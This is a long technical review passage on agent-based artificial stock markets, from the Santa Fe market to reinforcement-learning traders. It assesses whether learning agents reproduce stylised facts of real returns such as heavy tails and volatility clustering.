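Work on the Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market began in 1989. Arthur, Holland and colleagues (1996), in *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market*, describe a version with 25 traders, who divide their money between a bond that pays fixed interest and a share whose dividend varies at random. Each trader has 100 forecasting rules. A rule consists of a condition, such as "the price is above its 100-period average", and a forecast of the next price p plus the next dividend d:

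forecast = a(p + d) + b

Here p and d are the current values, and the numbers a and b differ between rules. The trader relies on the most accurate of the rules whose conditions currently hold. The number of shares it wants is

x = [forecast − (1 + r)p] / (λσ²)

where r is the interest rate, λ the trader's aversion to risk and σ² the variance it expects around the forecast. There is no order book. Each period has one price, at which total demand equals the number of shares.

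Every period, the traders update their estimates of how accurate their rules are. Less often, a genetic algorithm discards a trader's worst rules and makes new ones by mutating or combining good ones. When the algorithm ran every 1,000 periods on average, the traders' forecasts converged and the price stayed close to the rational-expectations equilibrium, where everyone shares the correct forecast. When it ran every 250 periods, many rules kept conditions based on past prices, and small bubbles and crashes appeared.

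Arthur and colleagues conjecture that volatility clusters because a trader who finds a better forecast changes the market, which leads others to change their forecasts too, in "avalanches" of different sizes. In support, they report that volatility became more autocorrelated when traders updated their estimates of their rules' accuracy faster.

*Time series properties of an artificial stock market* (LeBaron, Arthur and Palmer, 1999) analysed the market's price statistics in more detail. *The Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market Re-Examined* (Ehrentreich, 2002) reprinted the 1999 figures beside Ehrentreich's own, which came from a version with a corrected mutation step. The original step tended to add conditions to rules whether or not they were useful, and did so more often when the genetic algorithm ran more often. In the table, "returns" are the errors left after predicting each period's price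 plus dividend from the previous period's.

| Statistic | Original, every 1,000 periods | Original, every 250 | Corrected, every 1,000 | Corrected, every 250 | Corrected, every period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.05 |
| Autocorrelation of returns | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Autocorrelation of squared returns | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
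| Runs with significant volatility clustering | 44% | 100% | 20% | 40% | 100% |

Faster learning brought the original market slightly closer to Cont's facts, but its excess kurtosis was only 0.32, compared with the 13.9 that Rayner and colleagues measured in London shares. When Ehrentreich corrected the mutation step, the difference between faster and slower learning disappeared, and the traders eventually stopped using conditions altogether. He still found two regimes, but the second required much faster learning. Of the speeds he tabulates, only the fastest produced clearly heavy tails, and at that speed the returns had an autocorrelation of 0.49, which breaks Cont's first fact. These results undermine the claim by Arthur and colleagues that their complex regime was robust to changes in the parameters and the learning mechanism.

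### Switching to whatever worked

Brock and Hommes, in a model published in 1998, replaced evolving rules with a choice between a few fixed forecasts. The share of traders who use forecast h depends on its recent profit U:

n_h = exp(βU_h) / [exp(βU₁) + exp(βU₂) + …]

Economists call this a logit formula, and β the intensity of choice. If there are two forecasts whose profits differ by one, and β is two, then e²/(e² + 1), or 88%, of the traders choose the more profitable forecast. If β is zero, they split evenly whatever the profits, and if β is ten, almost all choose the more profitable one.

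Switching between strategies can unsettle a market. Suppose fundamentalists expect the price to return to its true value at once, while trend followers expect any gap between price and value to grow by half. If we ignore interest, the next gap equals the current gap multiplied by 1.5 and by the share of trend followers. A gap of $10 then shrinks to $7.50 if half the traders follow the trend, but grows to $12 if 80% do.

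If working out the true value costs money, traders stop doing it while the price is close to that value, because the research is hardly worth its cost. Once more than two thirds of traders follow the trend, the price moves further and further from the true value, until the fundamentalist forecast becomes profitable again and traders return to it.

Setting β to zero turns off the adaptation. The shares of the two groups are then fixed, and the price follows a linear equation. If the random shocks are independent and normally distributed, price changes have neither heavy tails nor volatility clustering, so in this model traders' switching between groups causes both.

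Lux and Marchesi's model, published in *Nature* in 1999, also has traders who switch between fundamentalist and chartist behaviour. Its chartists are either optimists, who always buy, or pessimists, who always sell. The simulated returns had power-law tails, little autocorrelation and slowly fading volatility.

Alfi, Cristelli and colleagues (2008), in *Minimal Agent Based Model for Financial Markets I*, reduced this design to a few equations. With N_f fundamentalists and N_c chartists among N traders, the price changes by

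Δp = (N_f/N) γ(p_f − p) + (N_c/N) [b/(M − 1)] (p − p_M) + noise

where p_f is the fundamental price, p_M is the average price over the last M steps, and γ and b set how strongly each group reacts. Fundamentalists pull the price towards p_f, and chartists push it further from its recent average. The probabilities of switching are proportional to:

- chartist to fundamentalist: (K + N_f/N) exp(γ|p − p_f|)
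- fundamentalist to chartist: (K + N_c/N) exp(b|p − p_M|/(M − 1))

The fractions N_f/N and N_c/N represent imitation, since traders are more likely to join a larger group. K is the tendency to switch without others' influence. The market is calm while fundamentalists dominate and turbulent when imitation turns many of them into chartists.

Alfi and colleagues say that in Lux and Marchesi's model, the term for the traders' gains matters little compared with imitation. If so, the traders adapt mostly to one another and only a little to their own results, which is learning in a rather weak sense.

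### Three motives in one trader

Chiarella and Iori's fundamental-chartist-noise trader combines both strategies with some randomness. In a common form, its forecast of the return is

r̂ = [g₁ ln(p_f/p) + g₂ r̄ + nε] / (g₁ + g₂ + n)

where r̄ is the average recent return, ε is random noise, and g₁, g₂ and n are the trader's weights. Suppose the price is 100, the fundamental price is 105, the recent average return is −1% and the noise is +0.5%. With weights of 1, 2 and 1, the trader expects a return of (4.9 − 2 + 0.5)/4, or about 0.8%. It then places a limit order based on the price it expects.

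The weights differ between traders but stay fixed, so these traders react to prices without learning. Rayner and colleagues used forecasts of this kind when they tested whether long memory in volatility depends on learning. An adaptive version, whose traders revise their weights, has become a baseline for newer models.

### Ten facts from one game

The speculation game of Katahira and colleagues has the highest score on Cont's list of any model they knew of. It reproduced ten of the eleven facts with a single set of parameters. The game has 1,000 players and works as follows:

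1. Players see the last five price moves, each recorded only as a large rise, small rise, no change, small fall or large fall. This gives 3,125 possible histories.
2. Each player has two randomly generated strategies. A strategy is a table that lists an action (buy, sell or wait) for every history.
3. A player who buys must later sell the same quantity before opening a new position, and one who sells first must later buy. This is a round-trip trade.
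4. The size of a new order is the player's wealth divided by nine, rounded down.
5. The price changes by the surplus of buy orders over sell orders, divided by the number of players.
6. After each round trip, the player adopts whichever strategy has the better record, counting imaginary trades for the one not in use. A player too poor to order one unit leaves, and a new one takes the place.

In *Heterogeneous wealth distribution, round-trip trading and the emergence of volatility clustering*, Katahira and Chen (2019) looked for the cause of the bursts of volatility. New players can order between one and twelve units. Repeated round-trip trades make a few players very rich, and the wealth distribution develops a power-law tail with an index of 1.94. Large price moves coincide with orders of more than 50 units, while the number of smaller orders hardly changes. The numbers of buyers and sellers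 stay nearly equal, so the bursts don't come from players rushing to the same side, which is what causes them in models based on imitation.

Katahira and Chen point out that the assets of the world's 500 largest asset managers also follow a power law, with an index of 1.54. This makes the assumption of unequal wealth realistic but doesn't show that large managers cause volatility clustering in real markets.

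| Fact | Result in the game | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Absence of autocorrelation | Within the noise after 13 steps | Unclear |
| 2. Heavy tails | Tail index about 3.8 | Large orders from rich players |
| 3. Gain/loss asymmetry | Absent | Players treat rises and falls alike |
| 4. Aggregational Gaussianity | Kurtosis falls over longer intervals, though not reliably below 20 steps | Returns with finite variance |
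| 5. Intermittency | Irregular bursts | Large orders from rich players |
| 6. Volatility clustering | Clear | Large orders from rich players |
| 7. Conditional heavy tails | Thinner tails after a GARCH correction, but still heavy | Unclear |
| 8. Slow decay | Exponential over the first 100 steps, at 0.6% a step | Probably the persistence of wealth |
| 9. Leverage effect | L falls to nearly −20 | The pricing rule |
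| 10. Volume/volatility correlation | 0.84 for five-step averages | Order sizes that depend on wealth |
| 11. Asymmetry in timescales | Expected sign, outside the noise up to lag three | Unclear |

The game produces a leverage effect even though its players treat rises and falls alike. Because of this symmetry, price changes measured in points cannot have a leverage effect, as in the symmetric markets of random traders. But the pricing rule sets changes in points, so a change of the same size is a larger percentage of the price after a fall, and percentage volatility rises. Bouchaud and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for single shares. Passing this test therefore requires neither learning nor fear of losses.

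The standard for some of the other passes is also lenient. Cont's eighth fact is that volatility correlations decay as a power law, but the game's decay exponentially over the range that Katahira and colleagues fitted. They say the rate is close to those they found for gold and IBM shares. The correlation of 0.84 between volume and volatility is far above the 0.06 to 0.47 that Safari and colleagues reported for Nikkei and crude oil futures, although the time intervals are not directly comparable. Several results, including the leverage effect, are averages over 100 runs, which reveal weak effects that a single series might hide.

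### Companies that learn

Simulated stock markets already used reinforcement learning by 2003, but not for the traders. *Simulation and Validation of an Integrated Markets Model* (Sallans, Pfister and colleagues, 2003) joins a stock market to a market for consumer goods. Two companies use reinforcement learning to decide what to sell and at what price, 200 consumers choose between their products, and 50 traders buy and sell the companies' shares. Each company's reward combines its profit with the change in its share price.

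The companies use SARSA, a relative of Q-learning:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − ρ)Q(s, a) + ρ[R + γQ(s′, a′)]

The symbols mean the same as in Q-learning, except that a′ is the action the company takes next rather than the best one available. Companies choose actions using the logit formula that Brock and Hommes used for forecasts, but with Q in place of past profit.

The traders follow fixed rules. Fundamentalists estimate a fair price from past dividends and expect the share price to move part of the way towards it. Chartists expect the average recent price change to continue. Each trader looks back over its own period, from 1 to 250 steps.

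Returns had a kurtosis of 57.8 and little autocorrelation, and volatility clustered and was correlated with trading volume. The companies' learning contributes a changing stream of profits and dividends. When the fundamental price stays constant for long, the share price settles towards it. Sallans and colleagues compared the learning companies' profits with those of a company acting at random, but did not do the same for share returns, so a random stream of dividends might have reproduced these facts just as well.

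### Slowing the learning or switching it off

LeBaron (2010) ran the most direct tests in *Heterogeneous Gain Learning and the Dynamics of Asset Prices*. His market has 16,000 traders and 4,000 forecasting rules. Each rule follows trends, compares the price with dividends, looks for patterns over the last three weeks, or buys and holds. The weight on a past observation halves every year in the rules with the shortest memory and every 50 years in those with the longest.

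With the full range of memories, returns had heavy tails, and the autocorrelation of absolute returns stayed positive for about a year. LeBaron then restricted the range:

- **Long memories only (40 to 50 years).** Returns were close to normal and independent.
- **Short memories only (one to five years).** Prices took off and crashed in quick bursts, but long periods of high volatility did not appear.

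Learning speed clearly matters here, but a mixture of speeds matched the facts best, not the fastest learning. In the long-memory test, LeBaron also raised the traders' risk aversion from 3.5 to 8 to keep the market stable, so memory length was not the only thing that changed.

The crashes happen because traders learn about risk as well as return. During a long rise, volatility is low, so traders with short memories think shares are safe and put almost all their money into them. They then have little cash to buy with when the price dips. A sharp fall raises their estimates of risk, so they sell, which deepens the fall and keeps volatility high.

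LeBaron also stopped traders from switching to better rules, and the usual facts remained. This removed only one kind of adaptation, because wealth still flowed to the traders with successful rules and the rules still updated their estimates. In another test, he removed the rules that look for three-week patterns. These rules controlled very little wealth, but without them the autocorrelation of weekly returns rose to about 0.2. In this market, Cont's first fact depends on traders who learn short-run patterns and eliminate them by trading on them.

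In one version of the minority game, a simpler ancestor of the speculation game, players' capital changes. Katahira and Chen note that this helps to produce heavy tails. Without learning, however, the game can hardly reproduce distinct volatility clustering.

Ghoulmie (2014), in *Switching by agents between two trading behaviors and the stylized facts*, provides a counterexample, with clustering but no learning at all. Of its 100 traders, some follow the news and the rest take the opposite side. In each period, every trader has a probability s of changing roles, whatever its profits. The size of the return depends on how unequal the two groups are, and because few traders switch at a time, a large imbalance lasts. Ghoulmie derives an autocorrelation for absolute returns of

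|1 − 2s|^τ

With s at 0.01, this halves about every 34 periods. Strictly, the formula describes the number of traders who follow the news. Volatility depends on the size of the imbalance but not on which group is larger, so its autocorrelation should be closer to the square of this, which halves about every 17 periods. Either way the decay is exponential, which is too fast at long lags to match Cont's eighth fact.

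The heavy tails in Ghoulmie's 2014 model have a separate cause, a rule that applies when the news is too weak for anyone to trade on. All traders then look for information in the next period and trade in the same direction. Without this rule, returns are close to normally distributed. *Heterogeneity and feedback in an agent-based market model* (Ghoulmie, Cont and Nadal, 2005) had identified feedback and differences between traders as the key mechanisms. The 2014 model has no feedback from prices to traders' behaviour, so volatility clustering can arise without it.

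### Too few traders, or the right parameters

The most awkward objection to these models is that their realism may depend on the number of traders, N. Alfi and colleagues found that the stylised facts in their market disappear when N becomes large. The simplest version of their imitation rule, which Kirman first used to describe ants choosing between two food sources, explains why. If KN is below one, nearly all traders crowd into one group, and occasionally the crowd moves to the other. If KN is above one, each group stays near half of the traders. With K at 0.005, these waves appear in a market of 100 traders, where KN is 0.5, but not in a market of 1,000, where it is 5.

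*Minimal Agent Based Model For The Origin And Self-Organization Of Stylized Facts* (2008) attributes the stylised facts to the finite number of traders. It rejects the usual defence of power laws in such models, which is that the models resemble physical systems at a critical point, where the same exponents appear whatever the system's details.

Alfi and colleagues answer the objection by letting the number of active traders vary. When many traders are active, the price is stable and offers few opportunities, so some leave. When few are active, the price swings widely and attracts others. The number of active traders therefore settles around a level at which bursts occur. This is plausible, since most people who could trade a share are not trading it at any given moment. But the modeller chooses the threshold at which traders enter and leave, so the answer works only if a wide range of thresholds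 leads to realistic prices.

The results from Ghoulmie's market also depend on the number of traders. With 100 traders, the usual imbalance between the groups is about 10% of the traders, and with 10,000 it would be 1%. The rare events in which everybody trades the same way would stay as large, so the tails would become much heavier.

The speculation game's results are sensitive to how many past price moves its players remember. Bursts are clear when players remember five moves and absent when they remember seven. Reducing the memory from three moves to two makes price changes more than a hundred times larger. Katahira and colleagues say that other settings also reproduce the facts, but the useful range of memory lengths is evidently small.

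Sallans and colleagues searched for good parameters with a random walk that favours settings where a chosen fact appears. Heavy tails and volatility clustering appeared at almost every setting, so the search was uninformative for those two facts. The main exception was that returns looked normally distributed when either chartists or fundamentalists made up less than about a fifth of the traders. The traders never change their rules, so this robustness is evidence that a mix of strategies matters, but not that learning does.

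## Do reinforcement-learning traders give more realistic prices than random ones?

The most direct comparison comes from Yao and colleagues, who ran one market of RL traders and one of ZI traders and compared both with real prices. The RL market matched the real data more closely, but only while its traders kept learning. The same networks produced heavy tails before any training, so part of the realism probably comes from the market's design.

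### What the designers fixed in advance

In the RL market of four market makers and ten liquidity takers, a maker's policy sets its two quotes from the mid-price m and the current spread s:

ask = m + s[(1 + a)/2 + b]

bid = m − s[(1 + a)/2 − b]

The policy chooses a, which sets the distance between the quotes, and b, which shifts both up or down. If both are zero, the maker matches the current best bid and best ask. With a mid-price of $10.00, a spread of two cents, a = 0.5 and b = −0.25, the maker asks $10.01 and bids $9.98. Its quotes are then three cents apart and centred half a cent below the mid-price.

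The formula multiplies the current spread, so a wide spread tends to produce wide quotes, which keep the spread wide, whatever the network has learned. Repeated multiplication by random numbers is a common source of heavy-tailed distributions, so this rule alone may give the market heavy tails and some volatility clustering.

A maker's reward combines profit with a target for its share of the orders on offer:

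R = ωα(G − γ|H|) − (1 − ω)|P − P*|

where G is its latest profit, H is the part of that profit that comes from holding shares, P is its share of the orders on offer and P* is its target share. The designers choose ω, α and γ, and set ω at 0.5 for every trader. Three makers have a target share of 50% and the fourth has a target of 100%. Their actual shares add up to about 100%, so they can't all reach their targets, and the reward keeps pushing them to offer more.

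A taker's reward has the same first part. The second part penalises any step that moves the taker further from its two targets, one for how often it buys and one for how often it sells. Across the ten takers, the targets add up to 4.8 purchases and 5.0 sales per step, so the design nearly balances buying and selling. For nine of the ten, the two targets add up to one, so a taker that met them would trade at every step. Because takers' orders also have a fixed size, trading volume can't vary much.

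Yao and colleagues tested the effect of changing the reward weights. When they rewarded takers only for profit and left the makers' reward alone, the standard deviation of the price averaged 21.2 and differed greatly between runs. When they did the reverse, it was 0.08. This is a more than 250-fold difference, so a result from one set of rewards may not hold for another.

### Three RL markets and a hundred random traders

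The traders learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that makes a trader more likely to repeat actions that brought more reward than expected, but limits how much its policy can change in one update. Each trader has its own network and sends orders to a realistic trading platform over a connection with random delays. Each step takes one second of real time.

The experiment compares three versions of this market:

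- **Untrained.** The networks keep their random starting parameters.
- **Frozen.** The same networks train for ten hours, or 36,000 steps, and then stop learning.
- **Still training.** The networks start where the frozen ones stopped and keep learning during the ten-hour simulation.

Yao and colleagues repeated this with ten sets of starting parameters. They also ran a separate market of 100 ZI traders, based on Farmer and colleagues' model. Their real data covered Google, Apple and Amazon on 21 June 2012.

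The ZI market differs from the RL markets in much more than learning. It has seven times as many traders, and they follow different rules for placing orders. The RL traders also have targets that differ from trader to trader, and *Emergence from Emergence* found that such differences were as necessary as learning. The untrained networks are a better control because they share the RL market's exchange, order rules and number of traders. These networks act almost at random, but within the limits the designers set.

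### Heavy tails before any training

The study reports average excess kurtosis for returns over four intervals.

| Market | 1 second | 30 seconds | 60 seconds | 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real shares | 92.26 | 5.11 | 3.51 | 2.41 |
| ZI traders | 3.15 | 1.13 | 1.23 | 0.84 |
| RL, still training | 10.24 | 6.68 | 5.29 | 3.76 |
| RL, frozen | 142.65 | 117.87 | 98.11 | 54.01 |
| RL, untrained | 74.25 | 38.12 | 26.65 | 16.86 |

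The RL traders still in training produce kurtosis closer to that of the real shares than the ZI traders do at every interval. The difference is clear at 30 seconds, where kurtosis is 6.68 for the RL traders, 1.13 for the ZI traders and 5.11 for the real shares. At 120 seconds, the RL traders miss the real value of 2.41 by 1.35, and the ZI traders miss it by 1.57. The ZI traders would have been closer if the real value had been 2.29.

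A difference that small could easily be due to chance. A trading day contains only 195 two-minute returns. Even if returns were normally distributed, a kurtosis estimated from that many would have a standard error of 0.35, and heavy tails make the error larger. The RL traders' lead looks larger as a ratio, since their kurtosis at 120 seconds is 1.6 times the real figure, while the ZI traders' is about a third of it.

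At one second, the untrained networks come closest of all to the real kurtosis, at 74 against 92. That ranking is weak evidence, because a few extreme returns can dominate a sample's kurtosis. But heavy tails in this market can't be evidence of learning, because untrained networks also produce them. Continued training made the already heavy tails lighter, which improved the match at 30 seconds and beyond but worsened it at one second.

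The frozen traders' results are puzzling because, at the three longer intervals, their market was further from real prices after ten hours of training than with no training. One unusual run can't explain this. A ten-hour simulation has 300 two-minute returns, and the excess kurtosis of 300 values can't exceed about 295. Even if one of the ten runs had reached that maximum, the other nine would have to average about 27 to give the reported mean of 54.

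A plausible reason is that each trader learned to deal with opponents who were also changing. Once all the policies freeze, the market may drift into conditions that the traders rarely met in training, and they can't correct their mistakes. However, the traders that kept learning also had up to twice as much practice by the end of the simulation, so their advantage could come from longer training instead of continued adaptation. Freezing the networks after twenty hours would help separate the two explanations.

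None of the simulated markets matches the speed at which real returns approach a normal distribution as the return interval lengthens. From one second to 120 seconds, kurtosis falls by a factor of 38 in the real shares, 3.8 in the ZI market and 2.7 in the market still in training. The one-second figure for real shares is the least reliable of these numbers. From 30 to 120 seconds, the RL traders come closer to the real shares than the ZI traders do, with kurtosis falling by a factor of 2.1 in the real shares, 1.3 in the ZI market and 1.8 in the market still in training.

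### Stronger volatility clustering

The other tests concern autocorrelation. In the real shares and in both kinds of simulated market, returns have a strongly negative autocorrelation at the first lag that fades to zero at later lags. Yao and colleagues attribute the negative value to the bid-ask bounce. The ZI runs are very similar to each other, while the RL runs vary about as visibly as the real data.

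Absolute one-second returns remain autocorrelated over many lags in every market, and more strongly with RL traders than with ZI traders. Squared returns show the same pattern, and their clustering in the ZI market is well below the real level. This is the study's best evidence that RL traders improve on random ones, because it doesn't depend on a narrow difference in kurtosis.

The results from Yao and colleagues are weaker evidence that learning makes prices more realistic. They discuss these results only for traders still in training, and plot the frozen and untrained groups in an appendix without discussing them. If volatility clusters as strongly in the untrained market, the rule that ties quotes to the current spread is a likelier cause than learning. The study also counts slow decay and volatility clustering as separate facts, although the absolute and squared returns used to test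 them measure much the same thing. It doesn't estimate a decay exponent, so the decay can't be compared with Cont's range.

The market makers' accounts also look realistic, but not because of training. Makers still in training earned an average of $1.26 million from the spread and lost $0.22 million on the shares they held. The other groups had similar results, so quoting on both sides of the market seems to be enough to produce this pattern. A measure of the risk from their shareholdings was almost the same for makers still in training (3,661) and untrained ones (3,698), and higher for frozen ones (4,565).

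### What learning did for a sudden sale

Learning made a clearer difference when Yao and colleagues disturbed the market with a rule-based seller, which sold 30,000 shares a second in each of 88 five-second bursts.

After a large sale, the price dropped and stayed down in the untrained market, returned to its earlier level in the frozen market, and recovered part of the way in the market still in training. Standard theory predicts a partial recovery, because a large sale may carry information that lowers the price permanently.

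The makers' policies show how this happened. When the order book was balanced, all three groups quoted similarly. When sales had emptied the buying side, the makers still in training set their buy and sell quotes further apart and centred them on a lower price. Real market makers protect themselves in a similar way when orders come mostly from one side.

This test favours the traders still in training, because they could learn from the sales during the simulation, while the frozen traders had encountered none of these sales in their training. The learners' response after dozens of identical sales at regular intervals is evidence that they can adapt to a repeated event, but a fund planning one large sale needs to know how the market responds the first time. The comparison with theory also covers only the direction of price changes, so a price that fell ten times too far and then partly recovered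 would pass.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed the takers' targets every 10,000 seconds so that the group favoured selling, then buying, then neither, then buying again, and the price broadly followed. Makers that kept learning widened their quotes in both falling and rising markets and shifted them in the direction the price was moving. The makers' response is more informative than the price movement, because the researchers had chosen the price's direction through the takers' targets.

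### Five hundred learners and eleven years of London prices

Lussange and Lazarevich built a much larger RL market and calibrated it to daily data. Their main simulations have 500 traders, one stock and 2,875 trading days. Each trader runs two learning algorithms, one to forecast the price and the other to trade on the forecast.

The forecast is a weighted average:

forecast = αT + (1 − α)B

Here T is a projection from past prices and B is the trader's own estimate of the share's fundamental value. The first algorithm makes three choices: whether T continues the trend, reverses it or takes an average; how far back to look; and how large α is. Each choice has three options, so there are 27 possible actions. The trader chooses among them based on recent volatility, longer-term volatility and the gap between the price and B. Traders can therefore learn to be more chartist or more fundamentalist.

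The second algorithm decides whether to buy, hold or sell, and how hard a bargain to drive. Each trader closes its position after a fixed period of between one week and six months, and then scores the result against its own past results, from 4 for the best 5% to −4 for the worst 5%. To reinforce a good action, it updates that action's probability π:

π ← π + β(1 − π)

The probabilities of all other actions shrink by the fraction β, and the trader applies this update once for each point of the score. With 27 equally likely actions, each starts at 3.7%. If β is 0.1, a single forecast with a score of 4 raises the probability of repeating that action in the same situation to 37%. These traders change their behaviour much faster than a neural network that learns from thousands of steps.

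For the calibration, Lussange and Lazarevich used 640 shares that traded continuously in London from January 2007 to January 2018. Using half of the shares, they tried every combination of four settings: the number of traders, how far their quotes departed from their forecasts, the size of moves in fundamental value and the loss at which a trader goes bankrupt. The ranges they list give 3,600 combinations.

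The simulated market matched the distribution of daily returns well. It also matched the autocorrelation of returns over periods from two weeks to a year and, apart from a few extreme rallies, the lengths of runs of rising and falling days. It matched volatility over long periods less well, which the researchers attribute to the financial crisis in the real data. It also missed some of the variation in how strongly trading volume was autocorrelated.

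Learning may contribute little to the good fit of the returns. The researchers generate the fundamental value themselves, with about 13 jumps a year that average 5.9%. Traders know this value to within about 2.4% on average, so even fundamentalists who never learned would move the price sharply after a jump. The researchers compare learners with random traders on profit but not on price statistics, so the study doesn't support their claim that learning makes prices more realistic.

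The researchers also tested whether a computer could tell real returns from simulated ones. They cut both series into short samples, calculated 787 statistics for each sample and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. With longer samples, it classified more than 90% correctly when it could use the order of the returns. With statistics that ignored order, it classified at most 70% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The simulation therefore reproduces the sizes of daily returns better than their order, which volatility clustering and most of the other stylised facts about memory depend on.

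### More random traders, fewer crashes

Lussange, Bourgeois-Gironde and colleagues (2019), in *Stock price formation*, came closer to testing learning by replacing up to 80% of the learners in the same simulator with traders that acted at random. Volatility fell at every horizon, trading volume rose sharply, and crashes (price drops of more than 20%) almost vanished once most traders were random. Bankruptcies fell from 23% to 19%.

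So learners make this market more turbulent than random traders do, at least in part. The change in volume complicates this, because random traders supply more orders on both sides, and a fuller order book would steady the price even if the learners behaved as before. The study also measures stability, not realism, and prices in a market with fewer crashes could be more or less realistic.

Changing the speed of learning avoids the problem of added random orders. Raising the learning rate hardly changed volatility but made crashes much more frequent. This is the most specific evidence from this group of studies that learning affects the tails of returns, and it fits LeBaron's finding that the speed of learning matters. However, crashes of more than 20% are only the far end of the tail, and the study doesn't report a tail index for each learning rate.

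Imitation had an even larger effect. In another experiment, a share of the traders copied the latest order of whichever trader was richest. Crashes multiplied and trading volume fell. Volatility also rose strongly, mostly once more than half of the traders were copying. Bankruptcies stayed at about 23%. When traders copied the poorest surviving trader instead, more than 70% of them went bankrupt once over a fifth were copying. Copying can therefore produce turbulence that a reader might otherwise attribute to reinforcement learning.

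The most successful learners leaned towards fundamentalist forecasts and the least successful towards chartist ones. This is unsurprising, because every trader in the simulator receives a fairly accurate estimate of the true value. Real investors have no such estimate, so the balance between the two styles may differ in real markets.

Two related papers vary other parts of the design. *Mesoscale impact of trader psychology on stock markets* (Lussange, Palminteri and colleagues, 2019) gives some traders psychological traits and finds that the market becomes more stable when more traders discount delayed rewards, and also when more are greedy. *Modelling crypto markets by multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Lussange, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2024) recalibrates the simulator to daily prices of 153 cryptocurrencies from 2018 to 2022 and reports an accurate match in both rising and falling markets.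 This match suggests that the design is flexible, but it would be stronger evidence of realism if settings chosen for London shares had produced it without recalibration.

### One learner among rule-based traders

Dicks and Gebbie (2022), in *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model*, added one learning trader to a market that already worked without learners. The other traders were chartists, fundamentalists and fast automated traders that supply limit orders. The simulated exchange matches each order as it arrives. Dicks and Gebbie argue that matching orders in batches, as the London simulator does once a day, averages over the orders and can create spurious correlations.

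The rule-based market was calibrated to one day of trading in one share in Johannesburg. The 95% confidence intervals for simulated and real data overlapped for four of eight statistics.

| Statistic | Rule-based market | Real share | Intervals overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail index | 1.23 | 1.99 | No |
| Hurst exponent of returns | 0.395 | 0.468 | Yes |
| Long memory in absolute returns | 0.506 | 0.443 | Yes |
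| Sum of the two GARCH parameters | 0.948 | 0.995 | Yes |

The tails of the return distribution were too heavy, and returns reversed too much at the first few lags. Volatility clustered, but the autocorrelation of absolute returns faded faster than in the real share. This faster fading seems at odds with the good match on long memory, but the confidence interval for the long-memory statistic was wide, from 0.38 to 0.63.

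The simulated market did not match the persistence in buying and selling that Mike and Farmer found in London, a regularity outside Cont's list. In real markets, the autocorrelation of trade signs (+1 if the buyer started the trade, −1 if the seller did) decays as a power law. In the simulated market, it decayed much more slowly and did not follow a power law. Dicks and Gebbie suspected that this was because the model had no trader who splits large orders. Mike and Farmer had proposed order splitting as the cause of the persistence.

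Their learner supplies this behaviour. It has a large block of shares to sell during the day and uses Q-learning to decide how to divide it up. Its results improved over about the first 250 practice sessions, then levelled off. It caused frequent crashes when it had larger blocks to sell, because most of the waiting orders in this market sit at the best price. A sale of 200 shares had nearly a 40% chance of using up the best bid.

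The learner left most of the price statistics as they were. Its larger orders could reduce the autocorrelation of trade signs, which makes a simulated market more realistic if it has too much of it. But a lower level of autocorrelation is not the same as a power-law decay, and the effect depended on how much the learner traded. The learner also made the Hurst exponent less realistic by lowering it when it was already below the real value.

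One learner may be too small a part of the market to affect how realistic prices are. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in a Realistic Limit Order Book Market Simulation* (2020) added a single RL trader to a replay of Nasdaq orders from 2003, and none of the stylised facts it computed changed significantly. This is unsurprising, since the recording supplied nearly all the orders. Training one learner in a realistic replay therefore gives almost no evidence about whether learners make prices realistic.

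*Many learning agents interacting with an agent-based market model* (Dicks, Paskaramoorthy and Gebbie, 2023) therefore uses several learners at once. Some buy and others sell, and some can use limit orders while others only send market orders. This removes a limitation of the earlier experiment, where the single learner could only sell. The learners can also compete for the same waiting orders, so the best way for one to split its order depends on how the others split theirs.

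### Random traders have improved too

Recent work gives RL traders a stronger random baseline to beat. In *Agent-based model of information diffusion in the limit order book trading*, Wilinski and Kanniainen (2025) kept their traders strictly zero-intelligence but connected them in a network. The market reproduced stylised facts when the network was scale-free, meaning that a few traders had very many connections and most had few. It did not reproduce them when the traders were unconnected, and regular grids and randomly linked networks did no better.

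Yao and colleagues took their ZI traders from a model already known to produce thin tails, so an RL market that beats it has beaten one of the weaker random baselines. A fairer test would also include random traders in a scale-free network, or a version of Maslov's market with a few cancellations, on the same exchange as the learners.

Some recent RL studies take realistic prices as an input. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Market Making as a Stochastic Control* (2025) trains a single RL market maker in an order book driven by random processes, which are configured to imitate stylised facts of the mid-price, spread, volatility and order arrivals. The resulting market reproduces those facts because of this configuration, not because of the learner. Such a study tests whether a learner can cope with realistic conditions, and it shouldn't count as evidence that learning creates them.

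Computing time has also limited the evidence. Each of the ten runs by Yao and colleagues took 20 hours because their platform works in real time. Ten runs is a small sample for a statistic as unstable as kurtosis. *JaxMARL-HFT* (2025) presents software that uses graphics processors to train many RL traders for high-frequency trading. Faster simulation would allow hundreds of runs and separate controls for the number of traders, the reward and the order rules.

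### Which facts the RL studies tested

Only three of these studies compare simulated returns with real ones in enough detail to be scored against Cont's list. None of the three tests intermittency, conditional heavy tails, the leverage effect, the correlation between volume and volatility, or the asymmetry in timescales. The entries for Dicks and Gebbie describe their rule-based market before they added the learner, but adding it changed few of the market's price statistics.

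| Fact | Yao and colleagues, still training | Lussange and Lazarevich | Dicks and Gebbie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Absence of autocorrelation | Passed after the first lags | Mostly passed | Passed after the first few lags; early reversals too strong |
| 2. Heavy tails | Passed, but one-second kurtosis far too low | Close match to the return distribution; no tail index | Passed, but tails too heavy |
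| 3. Gain/loss asymmetry | Left out | Not tested separately | Absent from both simulated and real returns |
| 4. Aggregational Gaussianity | Partly: kurtosis falls too slowly | Left out | Left out |
| 5. Intermittency | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| 6. Volatility clustering | Passed; stronger than with ZI traders | Partly: broad match at two weeks | Passed |
| 7. Conditional heavy tails | Left out | Left out | Left out |
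| 8. Slow decay of autocorrelation in absolute returns | Passed by eye; no exponent | Left out | Failed: fades too fast |
| 9. Leverage effect | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| 10. Volume/volatility correlation | Left out | Left out; volume tested only against its own past | Left out |
| 11. Asymmetry in timescales | Left out | Left out | Left out |

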